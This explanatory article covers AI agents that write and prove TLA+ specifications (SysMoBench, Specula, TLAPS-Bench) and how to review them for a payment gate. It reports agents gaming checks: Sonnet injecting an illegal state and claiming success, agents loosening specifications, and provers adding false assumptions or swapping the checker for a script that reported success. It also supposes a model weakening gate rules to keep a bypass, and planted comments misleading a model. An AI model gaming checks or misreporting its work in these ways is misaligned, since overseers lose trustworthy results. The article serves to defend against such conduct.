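Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper mishandles votes in leader election. Each ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from every other server, so a new vote overwrites the old one. Sonnet instead wrote `recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}`, a common textbook pattern that keeps both, so the specification can count votes that the real server has discarded. The payment gate's `granted` also keeps everything, which is right for a history variable but would misdescribe a database that stores only the reviewer's latest decision.

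The same specification also ruled out handling messages from later rounds, which servers do in every election. The real server first moves to the later round and then handles the message, but Sonnet's guard accepted messages only from the current round or earlier ones. TLC doesn't report missing behaviour as an error, so any bug in how the server handles these messages would have gone unnoticed.

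SysMoBench locates such mistakes by cutting each log into single steps and using TLC to check whether the specification allows each one. Ordinary trace validation stops at the first mismatch, whereas this method gives each action its own pass rate. However, it can't test an action that never appears in the logs. In one run, the logs didn't include one of the lock operations, so that action got no score. A payment gate's logs could easily lack `Stop`, because operators seldom use it.

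### Checking whole programs with Specula

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe a system of AI agents that starts from a program's source code and ends with reproducible bugs. Several of its developers had previously spent months on specifications of ZooKeeper and an operating system. Specula works in five stages:

1. Agents read the code, documents, tests and past bug reports, and propose invariants. They must cite evidence for each one.
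2. They write a specification from the code, then simplified versions for situations that look risky, such as a change in the group of servers.
3. They add logging to the program, run it, and compare the logs with the specification.
4. TLC checks the simplified versions against the invariants.
5. For each violation, the agents try to make the real program fail in the same way.

The evidence can show that a textbook rule doesn't apply. In Raft, servers must save an entry to disk before it counts as committed. MongoDB has an option to count an entry as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory. Specula found this change in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant to match.

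An agent that has to make a specification fit recorded logs can cheat by making the specification too permissive. In a specification of the database Kudu, an agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. All the recorded logs then matched, but TLC found that a delayed message could erase a committed entry. The real program prevents this by overwriting only entries that conflict. Comparison with logs exposes a specification that forbids too much. Checking invariants can reveal that it allows too much, but only if some invariant rules out the extra behaviour.

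With Claude Opus 4.8 as the default model, Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 42 of which were already known. TLC found 200 of them, and the agents noticed the others while reading and modelling the code. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 bugs to the developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57.

One of the confirmed bugs was a deadlock in a GCC library for multithreaded programs. A thread could wake up because there was work to do, find no sign of the work, and go back to sleep. The bug had been there for about five years. That run took six hours of computing, and people spent another hour and a half confirming the results.

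### How Specula rules out false alarms

Of the TLC violations that reached the last stage, 47.5% were real bugs, while 48.8% came from mistakes in the specification or the invariants. Without that stage, developers would have received about as many false reports as true ones.

An agent first tries to reproduce a violation through the program's public interface. If that fails, it adds delays between calls, then sets up conditions such as those left by a crash, and finally adds delays inside the program. It may not load an impossible state, call private functions or change the program's logic. Cheng and colleagues report no false positives under these rules.

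Reproducing a counterexample shows that the program can behave that way, but not that the behavior is wrong. Specula therefore also looks for damage, such as lost data or a crash, and searches documents and discussions for what the developers intended. The best evidence that a behavior is a bug is the developers' confirmation. They have confirmed about three-quarters of the bugs reported to them, but not yet the other 21. Cheng and colleagues did not report another 160 bugs, some of which were already known.

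The checks seem to matter more than knowledge of TLA+. Specula found 62 bugs across five systems, while the Claude model it used found two by itself and three with the standard TLA+ tools. Specula also needs a strong model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it found only 10 of the 62, and with Haiku 4.5 it found none.

Sonnet tried to reproduce 39 violations that were not real bugs. In 33 cases, it failed and eventually recognised the false alarm. In the other six, it broke the rules by putting an illegal state directly into the running program, then claimed success.

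If Specula finds no bugs in a company's gate, the gate may still have some. The agents may have left the part that contains the bug out of the specification. Only 0.9% of their invariants were liveness properties, although Specula also checks for deadlocks. A gate that silently loses approved payments but keeps handling other requests could pass both checks.

### What AI agents can prove

TLAPS-Bench, the benchmark for proofs, contains 265 properties from 95 specifications. Cheng and colleagues tested four GPT models on 70 of them. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, proving 31 in at least one of three attempts, at a total cost of $329. GPT-6 Astra proved 30 for $1,086. These scores understate what the models can do in general, because AI agents had already proved most of the 195 properties left out.

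The table gives some of the results at the highest effort setting.

| Specification | Properties | Proved by Sol | Proved by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLASH, a cache-coherence protocol | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A concurrent hash table | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Raft in etcd | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Raft in Microsoft's CCF | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ZooKeeper, as implemented | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| MongoDB's distributed transactions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
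| Wildfire, a cache-coherence protocol | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the FLASH properties concern liveness, so the agents are not limited to safety properties. Specifications that follow real code are harder to prove. When a ZooKeeper server falls behind, the simple protocol copies the leader's whole log to it. The real program can instead send the missing entries, remove conflicting ones or transfer a snapshot, and the proof has to cover each case.

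### Why most attempts fail

In 1,455 failed attempts, the agent left the proof incomplete. Typically it had not found an inductive invariant (a statement that every step preserves) strong enough to imply the property. Sometimes it had proved useful lemmas but never connected them to the goal. In another 537 attempts, the agent gave the entire property to the automatic provers without breaking it down. Syntax errors and timeouts were rare. These totals include many attempts by weaker models that proved little or nothing.

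Invariants are hard to find because they often aren't stated in either the specification or the property. For example, the proof of `PaidOnce` depends on the fact that a paid request can't return to "approved", which isn't part of `PaidOnce`. The automatic provers can check such a statement but don't generate it. TLC's usual search can also mislead an agent, because it tests a candidate only in reachable states. An inductive invariant must also hold after every step from any unreachable state that satisfies it.

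Astra ran into this problem with a protocol meant to give the same results as running transactions one at a time. It wrote a promising invariant and proved that the invariant held at the start and implied the property, but it could not prove that every step preserved the invariant. Random runs from the initial state found no violation, but they covered only reachable states. Astra then repeatedly sent the same large claim to the solver instead of splitting it into cases. A more useful test starts TLC from states that satisfy the invariant and checks whether one step can violate it. The benchmark's instructions for agents now include how to set this up.

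GPT-5.6 Terra failed to prove that ZooKeeper never has two active leaders in the same period. It wrote about 13,000 lines about messages, transactions and synchronisation before running out of its token budget. Astra proved the property by treating both a recorded vote and an acknowledgement still in transit as claims that a server supports a particular leader. This reduced the proof to showing that each step preserves these claims.

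No model proved the Wildfire property. It is a *refinement*, which means that every behaviour of a detailed specification must satisfy a more abstract one. The detailed one describes how processors exchange copies of memory, and the abstract one gives the rules for what a program may read. A proof has to trace each read to the write that supplied its value and find a permitted order for operations that overlap. Sol split the problem into runs with and without memory requests, and proved only the case without requests, in which no processor reads anything.

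A payment gate is far simpler than any of these systems. The proof of `PaidOnce` needs a two-line invariant, so a current model can probably find it. A gate that runs on several servers and elects a leader would be closer to the Raft examples, where the best model proved fewer than half of the properties.

### Protecting the checker from the prover

A team can use an AI model's proofs without trusting the model. TLAPS checks each step the same way no matter who wrote it, so nobody needs to read thousands of lines of machine-written proof. This works only if the model can't change what TLAPS checks or how the team gets the result.

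In TLAPS-Bench, agents cheated at these points by adding a false assumption, relying on an unproved lemma, and replacing the checker with a script that reported success. Cheng and colleagues built a safeguard against each.

- The specification and the properties are in read-only files. The agent can write only in marked regions of a separate file, where it may add definitions and lemmas but no new assumptions, constants or variables.
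- A program traces which lemmas each proof uses, directly or through other lemmas. The proof counts only if all of them have valid proofs. This matters because the system checks each property separately, and TLAPS can accept a proof that cites a lemma whose own proof fails.
- The final check takes place in a fresh environment with the original specification and clean copies of the tools. Only the agent's proof file goes into it.

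A company can do the same on its build server, as long as the agents that write the proofs can't change the server's settings. These safeguards protect the proof of the stated property, but even a valid proof is useless if someone has stated the wrong property.

### Whether the property is the right one

Work on TLAPS-Bench uncovered 46 faulty specifications and properties. Two of them, both from Specula, show how machine-written specifications go wrong.

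For etcd, the mistake was in the property. Raft guarantees that an entry committed in one leader's term will appear in the log of every leader of a later term. The machine-written property instead used the term in which a server created the entry. Raft can commit an entry long after it is created, so even a correct system can violate this version. An agent found a 47-step counterexample, and Cheng and colleagues corrected the property.

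The specification of HashiCorp's Raft library had a mistake in one of its steps. When a server received new entries, it acknowledged its whole log instead of only the part it had just copied from the leader. The real program acknowledges only the copied part.

The etcd property was too strict, so a counterexample exposed the mistake. If a property is too weak, TLC reports no violation and an agent may even prove it, so the team can't tell from the output that the rule they needed is missing.

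An AI model could easily weaken a rule for the payment gate without intending any harm. Suppose it writes `NoneAfterStop` for the split version, in which a stop can arrive between `Begin` and `Finish`. TLC reports a violation, and a test on the real program confirms that a payment can go out after a stop. The model has to decide whether the code or the rule is wrong. It finds no crash or lost data, and it sees a comment in the code that payments in progress will finish, so it replaces `NoneAfterStop` with the weaker rule that no payment begins after a stop. The new rule passes TLC, matches the logs and has a proof. It may even be what the company wants, but the operators who rely on the stop button have to decide that, because it can't be determined from the code. Such revisions are common. Specula's agents changed at least one invariant in 36 of the 48 systems, and many of these changes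 were necessary. For a network switch, an agent needed four revisions to state correctly when two gateways may both be on standby.

### Reviewing a machine-written specification

A reviewer should read the properties before the rest of the specification, because no tool can check whether they are the right ones. Before reading them, the reviewer can help avoid omissions by listing the expected properties in English, based on the company's policies and past incidents, without looking at the code or the AI model's formulas. Any item on that list without a matching formula is a gap. A reviewer who starts from the model's formulas is more likely to check each one and overlook those that are missing.

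| What to examine | Question to ask | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The source of each property | Does it rest on anything besides the code? | A rule that turns a bug into a requirement |
| Changes to the properties | Who approved each weaker version? | A rule relaxed to make a check pass |
| Guards on the agent's and reviewer's steps | Which line of code enforces this? | An agent that behaves too well |
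| Results for each action | How many logged steps did the check cover? | A `Stop` that nobody tested |
| The assumptions and bounds | Could the real system break them? | A second router, or a forgotten login |

Where a property comes from matters because most machine-written invariants are based at least partly on the program they are meant to check. The agents cited the code or its comments for 87% of Specula's invariants, often along with other evidence. This approach is reasonable for finding places where a program contradicts itself, but less suitable for checking a gate whose code is consistent but implements the wrong policy.

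People who can't read TLA+ can still help check an AI-written specification. An engineer can use TLC to produce a few runs that the specification allows, then describe them in plain English, such as "the reviewer approves a payment, the operator stops the gate, and the payment goes out". An operator will see at once whether that is acceptable. As with a hand-written specification, the engineer should also break the gate on purpose and confirm that the right rule fails.

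### When an AI model specifies its own gate

Reviewers need to take extra care when the software is meant to restrain AI models, perhaps including the one that writes the specification. The cheating in these studies looks like an attempt to pass a check with less work. It is not evidence that a model would sabotage a gate, but the same shortcuts would be dangerous in a gate's specification. The easiest way to make a gate pass TLC is to weaken a rule or leave out an awkward step, such as `Bypass`, which represents payments that avoid the gate. A model that wanted to keep a way around the gate could make the same edits. Because a reviewer could not tell the motive from the file, the review has to catch these edits whatever the reason for them.

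A second AI model can help with the review, but it may share the first one's misunderstandings, as in the gift-card task, where different models misread the same requirement. It is most useful when it has a different job, such as looking for harmful runs that the specification allows, without seeing the first model's explanations.

The evidence may also be unreliable. Specula's agents cited bug reports, proposed code changes and security notices for 74% of their invariants. At many companies, AI agents now write in these places too. An agent, or an attacker who slipped instructions into its input, could write in a comment that payments after a stop are normal. A model that later specifies the gate might accept this as proof that the stop rule is too strict. The evidence for a gate's rules should come from documents that the agents it controls can't edit.

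Counterexamples also need protection, because a reproduced violation shows how to get a payment past the gate. The team should keep it from the agents that use the gate until the flaw is fixed, which may mean doing the specification work in a separate environment with separate access.

An AI model can write the proofs with little risk if it can't tamper with the checker. It can also draft the steps of the specification, which engineers can compare with the program's logs. People should write the properties and the list of assumptions themselves and keep them in files that the model can't change. This is a small job for the payment gate, whose five safety rules fit in fewer than ten lines.
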